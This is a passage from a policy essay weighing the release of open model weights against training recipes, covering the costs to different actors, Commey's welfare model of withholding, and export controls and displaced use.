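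For a model of this size, the ranking of the two releases reverses depending on who receives them. The criminal group lacks the computing power and training staff it would need to use a recipe. The state can already pay for computing power, and a recipe saves it experiments and time. If the state would otherwise have spent two-thirds of its computing budget on experiments, a good recipe could free several hundred million dollars for training.

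The firm is the hardest case to judge. Ai2's Olmo 3 paper estimates that building a model with 32 billion weights takes 56 days on 1,024 chips, so the firm could build one from a complete recipe for about $4.1 million. Some firms would prefer that to a much larger model they can't fully control, particularly if they need to know exactly what is in the training data. The firm's position also changes quickly. If better methods cut the cost of training to a third each year, it could afford the $12 million run in about ten months, while the criminal group would have to wait about five years.

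The figures for the state assume that it can buy what it wants. A billion dollars will not help much if export controls keep the state from getting chips or if nobody in the country has trained a large model. It would then be in the same position as Libya with its centrifuge designs, and the weights could be more useful to it for years than the means to reproduce them.

Even for the criminal group, the ranking can reverse if the model is small and its developer has removed dangerous material from the training data. Training an unfiltered copy of one of O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost about $48,000, just within the group's budget if nothing went wrong. The group would therefore do better with the recipe and the unfiltered data than with the filtered weights. With both releases, it could train the published model on the removed text for about $4,000. A regulator who assessed the releases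 separately would miss much of the danger, which comes from combining them.

At the other extreme, a very large model is hard for the criminal group to use even with the weights. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running Kimi K3, and the group's $50,000 would rent that many for about 11 days. That may be enough for one well-planned attack, but not for a long campaign, unless the group finds a compressed version or a hosting company that doesn't screen its customers.

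### A welfare model of withholding

Commey tries to make this kind of comparison more exact. First posted in July 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to compare four policies for a model that already exists:

- The developer keeps control and offers hosted or restricted access.
- Selected defenders get the model first, and the public gets it later.
- The developer publishes the weights with default safeguards.
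- The developer publishes the weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups respond to the policy. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute if the developer withholds the model. Opportunistic adversaries, such as petty criminals, mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many companies and volunteers who maintain software.

The main variables are:

- λ, the rate at which a group obtains a good enough substitute while the developer withholds the model. The average wait is 1/λ years.
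- q, how much useful capability the model gives the group.
- b, the yearly benefits of a policy, such as privacy and competition.
- m, the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse.
- I, a one-time loss that reflects the developer's inability to recall the weights.
- ρ, the discount rate, which reduces the importance of later costs and benefits.

After t years of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). The capability that immediate release adds for that group, compared with withholding, is therefore:

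added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's starting values are λ = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39q for the adversaries after one year and 0.50q for the defenders. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. If λ were 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add nearly four times as much for the adversaries as for the defenders. Opportunistic adversaries have a λ close to zero, so they gain almost the full q in either case.

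Commey derives a simple release condition for a situation in which a hostile state already has a substitute. Withholding then does nothing to the state. Publishing the weights with safeguards is better than keeping control if:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δ means the change caused by publication, and h is the harm defenders prevent each year. The left side is the yearly gain after subtracting extra misuse, and the right side is the one-time loss expressed as a yearly amount.

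With Commey's starting values, publication adds 0.26 a year in general benefits and 0.21 in opportunistic misuse. At a discount rate of 0.35, the one-time loss of 0.38 is equivalent to a loss of 0.13 a year. Publication is therefore better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as large, they would have to prevent about 0.29. The units are arbitrary and Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so the calculation is mainly useful for identifying what a regulator would need to measure.

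With these values, giving selected defenders a head start of about 1.7 years does slightly better in the full model than publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them and keeping control in 18%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. Keeping control was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones.

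The model's weakest assumption is probably that λ stays constant, which means an adversary who has searched for two years is no more likely to succeed next month than one who started yesterday. But the cost of matching an AI model falls over time, so the chance of getting a substitute should rise. With λ = 0.95, the model gives sophisticated adversaries a 38% chance of having a substitute within six months. If the average wait were the same but the chance started low and grew, fewer would succeed that early, and a short delay would hold back both adversaries and defenders more than the model implies.

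Commey thinks another assumption matters more. His tests keep the same ranking of the three release policies by general benefit, so someone who doubts that publication brings wider benefits than an early release to defenders could reach a different conclusion.

The model covers only weights and treats the release of data and training code as fixed, but its formula for added capability can also be applied to recipes. For a criminal group that cannot train a model, q is nearly zero, so the recipe adds almost nothing however long the group waits. For a state with chips, q is large, and how much the recipe adds depends on how soon the state's own engineers would have found the same methods. The disagreement over independent discovery is about this timing, which someone could try to estimate.

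### Controls before publication and use that moves elsewhere

If publication is irreversible, controls need to apply before it happens. Khawam, who worked on export controls and sanctions at the State Department according to his Lawfare biography, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. His argument supports placing them at steps before publication, when someone can still refuse.

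A government can restrict the chips used for training, private transfers of weights or code, and access to the places where a developer stores them. It could also require a safety review before the first upload. An export rule on private transfers would not be enough to require that review, because US export law generally exempts whatever a developer makes public. The government would need to impose a new duty on publication itself, which would raise free-speech problems.

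Controls at an early step can still have gaps. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export law did not prevent these sales, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely military ties. Such customers might distil the model, and in June OpenAI suspended some users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of doing this.

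Early controls suit the means to reproduce a model somewhat better than its weights, because a developer can keep withheld training code on a few internal systems, while a company that sells access to a model has to let outsiders use it.

Gomes objects that restricting access may move dangerous activity elsewhere instead of preventing it. He expects that if governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies and turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that broad export controls may leave officials knowing less about where models are going.

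His evidence is suggestive but indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show people evading controls on chips and chatbots, but not how many people would move to unsupervised models if developers stopped publishing weights, or whether they would do more harm with those models.

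The order against Anthropic is more relevant because it restricted access to particular models. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. But it also notes that the government lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, so competition from other models may not have been the main reason. The order also worried allies. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could switch off their models overnight.

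The displacement argument is also an incomplete defence of open weights, because nobody supervises a downloaded model, whether the weights came from an approved release or an illegal copy. Gomes recognises this and wants chips to have built-in safeguards that can verify what people are running. Most chips now in use lack them, and he acknowledges that older hardware, the scale of the task and civil liberties are all difficult problems. In the meantime, governments could offer cheap, monitored cloud access, which he thinks would keep more users where somebody can supervise them.

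Restricting recipes would probably shift less activity elsewhere than restricting weights would. Millions of people can run a small model at home, and many could switch to another one unnoticed. Far fewer organisations can train a large model, and they need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from the companies that sell or rent them. These organisations could still recruit a competitor's engineers or develop the methods in secret, and officials might not find out until the finished model appeared.
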